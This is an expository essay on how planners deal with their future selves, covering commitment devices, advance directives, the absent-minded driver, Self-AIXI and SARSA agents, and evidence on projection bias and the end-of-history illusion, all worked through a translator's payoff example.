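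She may also be able to wait before deciding whether to bind herself. *Temptation with uncertain normative preference* (Stovall, 2018) models an agent who expects temptation but is unsure what will be best. This agent wants flexibility at first and the option to commit later, before choosing from the final menu. Suppose g is 0.1 and e is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, depending on how much other work the translator has that winter. If she can learn e first and then bind herself only when it is 0.7, the novel is worth 1/2 × 9.6 + 1/2 × 9 = 9.3. It is worth 9 if she binds herself at the start and 7.2 if she never does. Waiting won't work if temptation makes her stop wanting a careful translation before she has bound herself.

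### Partial commitments

Binding the later self to Careful rules out both Shortcut and the improved option. A device that removed only Shortcut would make the novel worth 10 + 4g − c, which is always at least as much as it would be worth under full binding at the same cost. But to write this into a contract, the translator would need to describe either an improvement she hasn't thought of or everything that counts as rushing.

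"Temptation-Driven Preferences" makes a similar point about commitment in general. People can rarely commit to an exact course of action, so they usually give something up to change their later incentives. They may overcommit, giving something up to prevent what would not have happened anyway, or undercommit, leaving the new incentives too weak. A commitment against one temptation can also make another harder to resist. Someone who locks money away to avoid overspending may find it easier to put off house repairs.

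A minimum standard leaves some room for judgment. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) studied people who will learn more about their need for money but will also be tempted to spend too much. They found that the best commitment always includes a minimum level of savings. Even the greatest need would not justify spending above a certain level, so a limit there removes no useful flexibility. Halac and Yared study the same trade-off for governments, which tend to overspend but can't write a budget rule for every possible shock.

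Penalties leave options open but make some of them less attractive. Suppose g is 0.1 and e is 0.4, so the novel is worth 7.2 without any commitment. The translator agrees to a fine for rushed work. Paying it would lower her utility by 3. If the fine lowers e to 0.1, the novel is worth 10 + 0.4 − 0.1 × 11 = 9.3. If she rushes because she is exhausted, the fine may not change her behaviour, and the novel is then worth 10 + 0.4 − 0.4 × 11 = 6, no more than the routine job.

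The best commitment can include a penalty that benefits nobody, which economists call money-burning. Ambrus and Egorov showed this in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, correcting a result in the 2006 paper. Such a penalty can help to separate need from temptation, because someone who really needs an option may be willing to accept the penalty when someone who is only tempted is not.

Delaying when a later self's changes take effect helps against present bias. Suppose a later self would get immediate relief worth 4 from abandoning her work schedule, but would suffer losses of 6 later. If she counts everything in the future at half its value, she weighs relief of 4 against losses of 3 and abandons the schedule. If the change can take effect only after two weeks, both the relief and the losses are in the future, so she weighs 2 against 3 and keeps to the schedule. She can still improve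 the schedule, but the improvement takes effect two weeks late. But if her values have changed permanently, she will wait out the delay.

In a field experiment by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, described in Lipman and Pesendorfer's *Temptation* (2011), customers could lock their savings until a chosen date or until they had saved a chosen amount. Either rule is easy to check, but neither distinguishes a tempting purchase from an emergency.

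Another person may be able to make that distinction, as Odysseus's companions did when they refused to untie him. The translator could agree not to depart from Careful unless her editor consents. If the editor approves improvements with probability a and shortcuts with probability b, and the arrangement costs c, the novel is worth

10 + 4ga − 8eb − c.

Suppose g is 0.2, e is 0.3 and c is 0.5. Leaving the later self free is worth 8.4, and full binding at the same cost is worth 9.5. Consulting an editor who approves 90% of improvements and 10% of shortcuts is worth 9.98, but the value falls to 8.7 if the editor approves half of each. With these figures, consulting the editor is better than full binding only if the editor is more than three times as likely to approve an improvement as a shortcut. The editor must also judge by the translator's present standards, because an editor who mainly wants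 the book finished early might approve the shortcuts the translator hopes to prevent.

### Binding a later self who has good reasons

So far, e has covered every case in which the later self takes Shortcut. She might do so by mistake, or because she has reasonably decided that she has given enough of her life to the book. The inequality includes a loss of 8 in both cases. In the second case, binding her may wrong her by overriding a judgment that is hers to make.

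Gul and Pesendorfer's interpretation avoids this conflict because they assume the agent's preferences don't change between the two periods. Removing a temptation then makes the agent better off without making any other self worse off. They contrast this with Strotz's model, in which the selves have different preferences, so removing an option can never be a clear improvement for all of them. But they point out that someone who always gives in to temptation behaves exactly as Strotz's model predicts. An observer therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether binding such a person protects their own preferences or sacrifices a later self's preferences to an earlier one's.

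Advance directives raise this problem in medicine. These are instructions people give about their treatment in case they become unable to decide for themselves. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her had described her as one of the happiest people he had ever known. She enjoyed mystery novels, though she seemed to skip around in them, and she painted the same picture again and again. Dworkin imagined that, before she became ill, Margo had signed a directive refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she got after developing dementia. If she then got an easily treatable pneumonia, her doctors would have to choose between following the directive and saving a life she appeared to enjoy.

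Dworkin thought that respecting Margo's autonomy required following the directive. When competent people change their minds, their latest decision replaces the earlier one. But he thought that autonomy involves shaping one's life according to one's own character and convictions, and that Margo could no longer do this. In his view, if she now expressed a wish to go on living, it would not be a decision that could cancel the directive.

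He also argued that following it could be in her interests. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying music or avoiding pain, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. Margo might have cared deeply about not ending her life in dependence and confusion. On Dworkin's view, she would still have this interest after forgetting it, just as an unconscious person can still have an interest in what happens to their children. He allowed that there might be other good reasons to treat Margo as she now wished, but insisted that doing so would violate her autonomy.

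The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that withholding treatment would plainly harm the Margo who exists now, for the sake of interests she no longer cares about. Dresser doubted that everyone cares as much about the overall shape of their life as Dworkin supposed. She also questioned whether the earlier Margo knew enough to decide. People who write directives may have mistaken ideas about what dementia is like, and their doctors may not have discussed the choices with them. Once they can no longer make decisions, they can't revise the document in light of experience or new treatments. Dresser also raised the possibility that dementia changes someone so much that the earlier and later Margo are not the same person, in which case the directive would let one person decide how another is treated.

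Unlike the objection about identity, the objection about information doesn't depend on a disputed theory of what makes someone the same person over time, and it applies even if we accept Dworkin's account of autonomy. If Margo signed because she expected to be miserable, her contentment is evidence that she was wrong, and she might have wanted her doctors to take it into account. But if she knew she might be happy and refused treatment anyway because she didn't want that kind of happiness, her contentment isn't evidence of a mistake. Dworkin's position is strongest in this second case, where Dresser has to rely on the claim that Margo's present welfare matters more than her earlier wishes.

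The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska rejected a different part of Dworkin's argument in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She argued that many people with dementia can still value things, meaning that they think them worth wanting, even if they can no longer grasp their lives as a whole. On her view, people who still have values can have critical interests and some claim to autonomy, though they may need help to act on those values. Dworkin's argument would then apply only to people whose dementia had also taken away their ability to value things.

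Advance instructions are easier to defend when the person will recover. Someone with bipolar disorder might ask to be treated during a future manic episode even if they refuse at the time. Afterwards they can say whether the treatment was right and change the instructions for the next episode, which Margo will never be able to do.

A person can also appoint a relative to make medical decisions. The relative can respond to treatments or circumstances that the person didn't foresee when writing a directive. But the relative also needs to know whether contentment in dementia is a reason to depart from the directive. Margo would have had to tell her relative this before she became ill.

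## Planning for later mistakes and forgetting

Margo had lost abilities as well as her earlier concerns, but a planner may also expect to lose ability while still caring about the same things. Suppose the translator's later self will want a careful translation as much as she does now, but will take Shortcut by mistake with probability e. Accepting the novel is then worth 10 − 8e by either self's utility function, so the routine job is better if e is above 1/2.

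Ignoring mistakes can also lead her to rank two projects wrongly. Suppose a publisher offers her a textbook too, worth 8 if she translates it carefully and 7 if she rushes. With no mistakes, the novel is better. If her error rate is e for both books, the textbook is worth 8 − e on average and the novel 10 − 8e, so the textbook is better once e exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. This is because rushing reduces the textbook's value by only 1, but the novel's by 8.

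### Walking beside a cliff

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's cliff-walking task, a standard example in reinforcement learning, shows the same effect in an agent that learns by trial and error. In the version in *Numerical Computing with Python*, the grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each move scores −1, except that a step into the cliff scores −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent moves in a random direction 10% of the time to keep learning.

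The task compares two ways of learning what a move is worth. Both add the move's immediate reward to an estimate of what will follow, but Q-learning assumes that the best action will follow, while SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next. *Temporal Difference Learning*, a teaching page, compares the two for a move down to the edge of the cliff. Without discounting, the estimates are:

Q-learning: −1 + max over a of Q(edge, a)

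SARSA: −1 + Σ π(a | edge) · Q(edge, a)

Here Q(edge, a) is the estimated value of taking action a at the edge, and π(a | edge) is the probability that the agent will take it, including its random moves. Q-learning therefore estimates V, the value under the best later choices, and SARSA estimates W, the value under the agent's own policy.

Q-learning finds the shortest route, which runs along the edge and takes 13 moves. SARSA finds a longer route through the upper part of the grid. While both agents keep making random moves, SARSA's total reward settles at around −25 per attempt and Q-learning's at around −50.

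The agent moves at random 10% of the time, and a random move at the edge has a one-in-four chance of going down, so the agent falls with probability 0.025 at each square. The chance of a fall over ten squares is about 22%. Going along the top row takes only four extra moves, a small loss compared with a 22% chance of losing 100. By the same rough count, the edge is the better route only if the agent moves at random less than about 1.6% of the time. If the agent gradually stops moving at random, both methods eventually lead to the shortest route.

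Lecture slides from UBC (2021) give a smaller example, in which an agent that picks its preferred action 80% of the time also learns a safer route. The slides attribute SARSA's lower values to the route being suboptimal. But SARSA's values would be lower than Q-learning's even on the same route, because they account for the times the agent doesn't pick its preferred action.

Unlike the translator's tiredness, the cliff walker's random moves are deliberate. This difference matters if the walker can stop exploring whenever it likes, since it could then take the short route safely. If it will keep making random moves, the best route is the same whether or not they are deliberate.

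### An agent that predicts its own actions

SARSA learns from experience how its slips affect its results. An agent could also predict its later actions and plan around the predictions. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines such an agent, Self-AIXI, a variant of Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, AIXI. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and weights each by its probability given the history. It then searches all possible future actions for the best plan, which no computer could do.

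Self-AIXI also considers many environments, but it doesn't search for the best plan. Instead, it assigns probabilities to the policies it might itself be following and updates them as it observes its own actions. It values an action as follows:

Q(h, a) = Σ ω(π | h) · w(ν | h) · Q(h, a; π, ν)

The sum runs over all pairs of a policy π and an environment ν. Given history h, ω(π | h) is the probability that the agent is following π, and w(ν | h) is the probability that it is in ν. Q(h, a; π, ν) is the value of taking action a now and following π afterwards in ν. Self-AIXI takes the action that makes this sum largest. It therefore optimises only its present action and uses ω to predict its later ones.

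Suppose a translator who plans like this repeatedly faces the choice between Safe and Ambitious. She thinks that either she is always careful or she is careful only one time in five. If she gives a probability of 0.4 to always being careful, she expects to be careful with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. The novel is then worth 6.16, so she accepts it. Halfway through, she compares 10 with 2 and takes Careful. This raises her probability that she is always careful to about 0.77, and the next novel is worth about 8.5 to her. But if she had started at 0.3, the novel would have been worth only 5.52, so she would have taken the routine job every time and never learned how careful she was.

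Self-AIXI's mistakes are thus in its forecasts. At each step it takes the best action according to its current estimates, whereas the cliff walker sometimes moves at random. Catt and colleagues argue that its forecasts improve until its expected performance matches AIXI's. Their proof has three steps:

1. Self-AIXI's predictions of its own actions come to match what it does, provided that its own policy is among those it considers.
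2. Once they match, choosing the best present action gains almost nothing over the action it predicted.
3. If changing a single action could hardly ever improve a policy, the policy is close to optimal.

The third step also requires, roughly, that one departure from the agent's usual behaviour does not lead to situations where the agent falls much further short of the best policy than usual. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in some exotic cases. They also tested practical approximations of both agents in five environments, and the Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two.

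*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a case where Self-AIXI never reaches the best policy. At every step, an agent can choose "up" for a modest reward or "down", which gives no reward for k steps but then gives more than "up" for as long as the agent keeps choosing "down". The agent optimises its next k actions (for Self-AIXI, k is 1) and predicts the rest. If it is convinced that it will go back to "up" after those k steps, it expects no reward from "down" and never tries it. It therefore never corrects its pessimism about itself, like the translator who started at 0.3. The example requires a prior chosen specifically to cause trouble, so it doesn't show that the failure is common.

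According to *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), which cites a 2025 critique by Wyeth, the original proof makes unjustified assumptions. The paper proposes that Self-AIXI should sometimes act at random, and proves without those assumptions that this version eventually comes within a small margin of optimal performance. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) also notes that Self-AIXI must explore enough to learn correctly about the world. The translator could similarly accept an occasional novel that she expects to translate badly, to check whether her view of herself is still right.

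*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that Self-AIXI also describes how people plan, since we plan without knowing what strategy we will end up following. It adds that one way of defining Self-AIXI's values would make it a causal decision theorist for one step at a time. Such an agent considers what its present action causes but doesn't treat the action as evidence of what it will do later. Under this definition, the translator's decision to be careful today would not make her more confident that she will be careful tomorrow until she has observed it.

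### Practice, simpler tasks and early action

So far the planner has only predicted the error rate, but her present actions can also change it. Suppose the translator will make a mistake with probability 0.4 if she does nothing, and with probability 0.1 if she practises first. Practice raises the value of the novel from 6.8 to 9.2, a gain of 2.4. If practising itself makes her worse off by 1, her net gain is 1.4.

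The same reduction in errors can be worth much less, because she can always take the routine job instead.

| Error rate without practice | Error rate with practice | Best option without practice | Best option with practice, before its cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | Novel, 6.8 | Novel, 9.2 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | Routine job, 6 | Novel, 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | Routine job, 6 | Routine job, 6 | 0 |

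If practising lowers her payoff by 1, it is worthwhile only in the first case. In the last case, she would still make too many mistakes to accept the novel, so practising gains her nothing. She may also have to practise before she knows whether anyone will offer her a novel. With the figures in the first row, she should then practise if the chance of an offer is above 1/2.4, or about 42%.

Some work is also practice for later work. Suppose the translator will choose between a novel and a routine job this year and again next year. Her error rate is 0.55, so this year's novel is worth 5.6, while a routine job is worth 6. But if translating the novel would lower her error rate to 0.2, next year's novel would be worth 8.4. Two novels would then be worth 14, and two routine jobs only 12. If she judged each year separately, she would take the routine job both times and never improve. To avoid this,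 she can describe each choice node by her competence as well as her options there, and let her actions change both.

When practice won't help, she can make the later task easier. Suppose a careful translation depends on four later decisions, and a mistake in any of them leaves her with the result of Shortcut. If she has a 10% chance of getting each one wrong, she gets all four right about 66% of the time, and the novel's expected value is 7.25. If she settles two of them now, perhaps by drawing up a list of names and technical terms, the chance rises to 81% and the expected value to 8.48. The list is worth making if the effort takes away less than about 1.2 in value. Practice would also help with later books, but the list might still work when she is too exhausted for practice to make much difference.

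Acting early makes sense when competence is falling. If the translator's error rate on the difficult part is 0.1 now and will be 0.4 later, doing it now gains 2.4, minus whatever she loses by rearranging her work. If her competence will rise instead, the same reasoning favors waiting, unless it improves only with practice, in which case waiting alone won't help.

Acting early can also mean acting with less information. In the earlier example of the publisher that might go bankrupt, settling on Careful in advance is worth 10, and waiting for the news is worth 10.4 if she then chooses correctly. A wrong choice loses her 10.5 if the publisher has survived and 2 if it hasn't. If she makes one with probability e, waiting is worth

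10.4 − (4/5 × 10.5 + 1/5 × 2)e = 10.4 − 8.8e.

Waiting is better only if her later error rate, e, is below about 0.045. If she would err one time in ten, she would do better to decide in advance and ignore the news, even though it is free and relevant. Like the case for practice, this conclusion depends on a reasonable estimate of her later error rate, one that accounts for any decline in her abilities with age.

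### The absent-minded driver

Forgetting can spoil a plan even if the agent makes no mistakes with the information it still has. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4, he must leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he can't turn back and will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one, he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

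Agents have imperfect recall if they lose information they once had, including information about their own actions. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the absent-minded driver might remember every intersection and still be unable to work out that he is at the seventeenth, so his case needn't involve a failure of memory in the ordinary sense. The same model could describe an organisation that has to give identical instructions to people acting at different times.

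The driver can't plan to continue at the first exit and leave at the second, because he can't tell which is which. If he always leaves, he gets 0. If he always continues, he gets 1. But he can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff is highest when p is 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Randomising helps because the driver should act differently at the two exits but must use the same rule at both, and a random rule sometimes leads him to act correctly at both. Piccione and Rubinstein show that randomising can improve on every fixed plan only if the agent may face the same situation twice without knowing it. Someone who merely forgets a fact always has a fixed plan that is at least as good as any random one.

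### Changing the plan on the road

The puzzle begins when the driver reaches an exit. If he follows the 2/3 rule on many trips, he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so he should think he is at the first with probability 0.6. He might now consider continuing with some new probability p from here on. His expected payoff would be

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p².

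This is highest when p is 1/3, where it equals 1.8, while keeping to the 2/3 rule gives 1.6. The driver therefore seems to have a reason to change his plan, even though he always knew he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed since he was in the bar. But if he continued with probability 1/3 at both exits, his average payoff would be only 1, which is worse than under the original plan.

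The only rule the driver wouldn't want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which gives him an expected payoff of only about 1.19. The sophisticated planner in earlier sections also settles for a plan that later selves will carry out, but that planner's preferences change over time, while the driver's stay the same.

Oddly, his expected payoff also rises from 4/3 to 1.6 when he reaches an exit, even though he was certain to reach one. In nine typical trips, he leaves at the first exit three times, gets home twice and ends up at the motel four times. The payoffs add up to 12, or 4/3 per trip. But he sees an exit 15 times, because he reaches two exits on each of the six trips when he doesn't leave at the first. If he averages over these 15 occasions, he counts those six trips twice and gets 24/15 = 1.6. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, observe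 that absent-mindedness can change probabilities in this way without any new information.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) accept that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but deny that there is a paradox. Their main argument, as quoted in Piccione and Rubinstein's *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), is that the driver at an exit can decide only what to do there. He knows that he will reason the same way at the other exit, but he can coordinate the two choices only before he sets out.

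He should therefore treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. If he expects to continue there with probability 2/3, leaving now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1, which is also 1.6. Since neither is better, he has no reason to depart from the plan.

This reply finds an error in the calculation that favoured 1/3. The driver assumed that he would use his new rule at any later exit, but he worked out where he was as if he had used the old rule at any earlier one. If he reasons the same way at every exit, he can't change the rule at one and not the other. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* likewise concludes that the danger of his abandoning the plan is only apparent.

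Piccione and Rubinstein find the reply plausible but not compelling. They ask why the driver should believe that changing his mind now tells him nothing about what he will do later in identical circumstances. If he instead assumes that he will make the same change at the next exit, he arrives at the 4/9 rule again. The disagreement is partly about whether an agent should treat its present choice as evidence about its other choices, a question that also arises in defining Self-AIXI.

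A blog post by Wei Dai, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asks why the driver doesn't just remember or recalculate the best plan and follow it. Following the best plan would also work if he couldn't randomise, a case in which the reply by Aumann and colleagues gives him no stable choice. If he expects to continue at the other exit, he should think each exit equally likely, so leaving is worth 2 and continuing only 1. If he expects to leave at the other exit, he must be at the first one, where continuing will get him home. Yet from the bar, always continuing is the better of the two fixed plans. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves say that committing to the plan that is best in advance is obviously the right rule to follow. They find it unsettled how to describe the reasoning of a driver who reconsiders that plan.

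An agent who takes her other choices as given can also get stuck in a bad plan, as another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples shows. Suppose the translator must choose between two systems for spelling foreign names and will have forgotten her choice by the second half of the book. Using system A throughout is worth 7, using system B throughout is worth 10, and mixing them is worth 2. If she expects to use A later, she should use A now, and if she thinks she used A earlier, she should use A later, because switching in only one half would mix the systems. She has to compare whole plans to see that B is better.

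### Memory aids

Piccione and Rubinstein don't allow the driver any memory aids, but a driver planning a real trip could leave himself a note. An aid that always worked would get him home every time and raise his expected payoff from 4/3 to 4, so he should be willing to give up any amount of payoff below 8/3 for it.

An unreliable aid can also be valuable. Suppose he puts a note on the dashboard after passing the first exit, and notices it at the second with probability m. If he sees the note, he leaves. If he doesn't, he continues with probability p. His expected payoff is

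4p − 3(1 − m)p².

When m, the chance that he notices the note, is 0, this is the original problem. As m rises, he should continue more often when he sees no note. Once m reaches 1/3, he no longer needs to randomise. He should always continue unless he sees the note, and this plan is worth 1 + 3m. If he notices the note half the time, the plan is worth 2.5, nearly twice what he could get without a note.

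Like a resolution, a note can preserve a conclusion without the facts behind it. Piccione and Rubinstein compare this to an officer who can't describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can tell them whether to fire.

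## How well people foresee their own changes

A note on the dashboard helps only if the driver foresees that he will forget. The other methods described so far also depend on forecasts. The sophisticated translator has to know what she will want halfway through the novel. To decide whether to bind her later self, she also has to estimate how likely that self is to rush the work or improve on it. Psychologists and economists have tested how well people make such forecasts.

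### Hunger, weather and projection bias

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), argue that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how far. They call this projection bias, and in its simplest form they model it as follows:

predicted utility of c in state s = (1 − α) · u(c, s) + α · u(c, s′)

Here c is what the person will consume, s is the state they will be in when they consume it (hungry or addicted, for example), and s′ is their state now. If α is 0, the prediction is correct. If α is 1, the person expects their tastes to stay exactly as they are.

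Suppose the translator now values Careful at 10 and Shortcut at 2, and will later value them at 3 and 7 on the same scale. She predicts that Careful will be worth 3 + 7α to her and Shortcut 7 − 5α. If α is below 1/3, she correctly predicts that she will take Shortcut and turns the novel down, so the bias does her no harm. With any α above 1/3, she accepts the novel and ends up taking Shortcut, which she now values at 2, just as a completely naive planner would.

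Some of the best evidence for projection bias comes from a field experiment on snacks. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack that would arrive a week later. Some chose immediately after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry. The snack would arrive at one of the same two times. The options were fruit, chocolate bars, crisps and nuts. The table gives the percentage who chose something other than fruit.

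| | Snack due late in the afternoon | Snack due after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose late in the afternoon | 78% | 42% |
| Chose after lunch | 56% | 26% |

People who chose and ate at the same time of day didn't have to imagine a different state, so their figures of 78% and 26%, which are 52 percentage points apart, can serve as a standard. The figure moved 36 points in the right direction when hungry people chose for a time after lunch, and 30 points when people who had just eaten chose for the late afternoon. Both groups therefore allowed for roughly 60 to 70% of the effect of hunger. These are percentages of people, not utilities, so they don't measure α itself.

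The experiment used the time of day as a stand-in for hunger, and people might want chocolate at five o'clock for other reasons. However, in an eye-tracking experiment, March and Gluth (*The Hungry Lens*, 2025) found that hungry people do give taste more weight relative to health.

A week later, Read and van Leeuwen let everyone choose again. About 70 of the 99 people who had asked for fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, while only about 5 of the other 101 switched to fruit. Many of the people who switched were as hungry or as full as when they first chose, so a failure to imagine hunger can't explain their switch. It fits the present bias described earlier.

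This doesn't show that they were naive planners. The experimenters had asked them to choose the snack they would want a week later, but some may have chosen the snack they thought they ought to eat. A sophisticated planner might order an apple because she expects to crave chocolate. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that people demanded more self-control of their later selves than of their present ones.

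Projection bias also seems to affect forecasts of more lasting changes. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 1978 study that used a scale on which 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. People who weren't patients predicted that life on chronic dialysis would rate 0.39, but dialysis patients rated theirs at 0.56. The patients might have used the scale differently. A later study avoided comparing different people by following patients waiting for a kidney transplant. After a year, those who received one rated their lives lower than they had predicted, and those who didn't rated theirs higher.

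Noise may be an exception to the claim that people correctly predict the direction of their own changes. People expect to get used to noise, but Loewenstein and colleagues report that they tend to become more irritated by it.

In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, the economists Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) looked for the same bias in orders for cold-weather items such as coats. They estimated that a temperature 30°F lower on the day of the order raised the probability of a return by 3.95%, as one would expect if customers overestimated on cold days how much they would want warm clothes later. The effect is small, but it comes from real orders, whereas most earlier evidence came from laboratories and surveys.

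*The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (2015) found that weather at the time of purchase strongly affects whether people buy convertibles or four-wheel-drive vehicles. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Seduction of a Sunny Day*, people who bought convertibles in warm spells also traded them in sooner. Projection bias could explain this, but so could salience, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever stands out. On a sunny day, a buyer may think mostly about the folding roof without misjudging their later tastes.

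*Weather and the Psychology of Purchasing Outdoor Movie Tickets* found a similar effect on advance sales for an outdoor cinema and adds another possible explanation. Customers may expect today's weather to continue, even when a reliable forecast is available. Their mistake would then be about the weather rather than their own tastes. The field studies therefore show that people give too much weight to present conditions, but they don't cleanly measure how badly people predict their own tastes.

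### Changes over ten years

In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson studied slower changes. They recruited most of their more than 19,000 participants through the website of a French television programme, and about four in five of those recruits were women. In the first study, 7,519 adults aged 18 to 68 filled in a short personality questionnaire. Some then filled it in again as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later.

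The researchers compared how much people of each age expected to change over the next ten years with how much people ten years older said they had changed over the past ten. For example, they compared 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' recollections. At every age, people predicted less change than the older group recalled. The same was true of basic values in a sample of 2,717 people, and of preferences such as favourite food and music in a sample of 7,130. The gap was largest for values.

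Another 170 people answered questions about concerts. Those who named their current favourite band would pay an average of $129 to see it in ten years, while those who named their favourite band of ten years ago would pay $80 to see it in the coming week. Quoidbach and colleagues conclude that people overpay for future chances to indulge their present tastes. But the prices were hypothetical, and people might have failed to foresee a decline in the bands rather than a change in themselves.

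The main studies compare forecasts with memories, which is an obvious weakness. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the effect would be easier to believe with data on actual change. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, a gap between the two could appear even when their forecasts are accurate.

Quoidbach and colleagues anticipated the objection that people may misremember how much they have changed. They compared their results with data on 3,808 Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart, using a measure of agreement on which higher numbers mean less change. Agreement was 0.52 between the Americans' two tests, 0.51 between present and recalled personality in the French sample, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. People therefore seemed to recall about the right amount of change but predict too little.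 Quoidbach and colleagues also argued that people are unlikely to misremember who their best friend was.

The American comparison is weaker than it looks, because part of the difference between 0.52 and 0.65 may be ordinary inconsistency in answering. People answer questionnaires a little differently on different days even if they haven't changed. This lowers the agreement between two tests taken years apart, but the French participants gave both sets of answers in one sitting.

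Another objection is that people who forecast "no change" may still expect to change. Suppose someone is sure that their extraversion will move by two points but has no idea in which direction. Their best single guess is their current score, which the study would count as a prediction of no change. Quoidbach and colleagues therefore asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed as a person and how much they would change. The gap between reported and predicted change remained, although it isn't clear how people interpret such a general question.

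The forecasts may also be reasonable for some traits. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open and extraverted over ten years but didn't expect to become more so. This broadly matches how these traits develop, since openness rises until adolescence and then levels off. But it can't fully explain the gap, because Quoidbach and colleagues also found it among people over 50.

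*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) tested 155 American students twice, a year apart, and 203 graduating students twice, four months apart. On average, the students changed much more than they had predicted, by 0.72 standard deviations. They also remembered less change than had occurred, though this error was smaller, at 0.51 standard deviations. Memory errors therefore don't explain away the illusion, since that would require students to remember more change than had occurred.

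Inconsistent answers may also have inflated these figures. Only a ten-item personality questionnaire departed from the pattern, and it was the more reliable of the two personality measures. In a separate sample, scores taken two weeks apart correlated at 0.92 for the ten-item version and 0.80 for the five-item version.

The study's results on the direction of change are less open to this objection, because random errors tend to cancel out. Students predicted more improvement than they experienced, by about 0.22 standard deviations, and largely failed to foresee decline. On a personality scale from 0 to 100, students whose scores fell dropped 12 points on average after predicting a rise of almost 4, while those whose scores rose gained 13 after predicting 8.

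The most recent large study, *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change on average between the ages of 15 and 90. They thought personality traits changed less than almost anything else on the list. But data on 166,971 people in four countries showed that average changes in personality were comparable to, and often larger than, changes in life satisfaction, health and income. A planner who relied on the common view would start from a false assumption, although someone can be wrong about people in general and still be right about themselves.

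### Gym contracts and locked savings

The things people pay for can show how much self-control they expect to have, but the same behaviour may have opposite explanations. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) point out that present-biased people may put off receiving money whether they are sophisticated or naive about their bias. A sophisticated person may tie up savings so that a later self can't spend them, while a naive one may keep postponing the effort of arranging a better retirement plan.

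In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a contract with a monthly fee of more than $70 went an average of 4.3 times a month. They paid more than $17 per visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 per visit. They lost an average of about $600 each over the whole membership.

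A naive planner would make this mistake because she expects to go more often. A sophisticated planner might choose the monthly fee on purpose, because it makes each further visit free and so gives her later self less reason to stay at home. Data on cancellations help to distinguish the two explanations. The monthly contract cost more than the annual one and renewed automatically, but members could cancel it at any time. Even so, monthly members were 17% more likely than annual members to stay enrolled beyond a year. Someone who knows she will put off cancelling has little reason to pay extra for the right to cancel. DellaVigna and Malmendier conclude that the leading explanation is overconfidence, either about self-control or about how efficiently people will deal with chores like cancelling.

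The savings accounts in the Philippines, described earlier, suggest by contrast that some people do foresee their self-control problems. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered the accounts to 710 randomly chosen clients of a bank, and 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among those offered the account than in the control group. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed present bias were more likely to open one, as the sophisticated model predicts. The clients who declined may have been naive, or they may have had no self-control problem or needed access to their money. Some who accepted may have wanted to protect their savings from relatives rather than from themselves.

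Later studies cast doubt on whether people who choose a commitment know what they need. John's *When Commitment Fails* (2020) describes another Philippine experiment, in which clients chose a regular savings plan and set their own penalty for missing payments. Average savings rose, but 55% of the clients who took the account broke the plan and lost money. John suggests that many knew they had present bias but underestimated it, so they chose penalties that were too weak. Similarly, the translator's fine for rushed work leaves her worse off if she pays it and rushes anyway. Clients who seemed more fully aware of their present bias were less likely to take the account, and less likely to default if they did.

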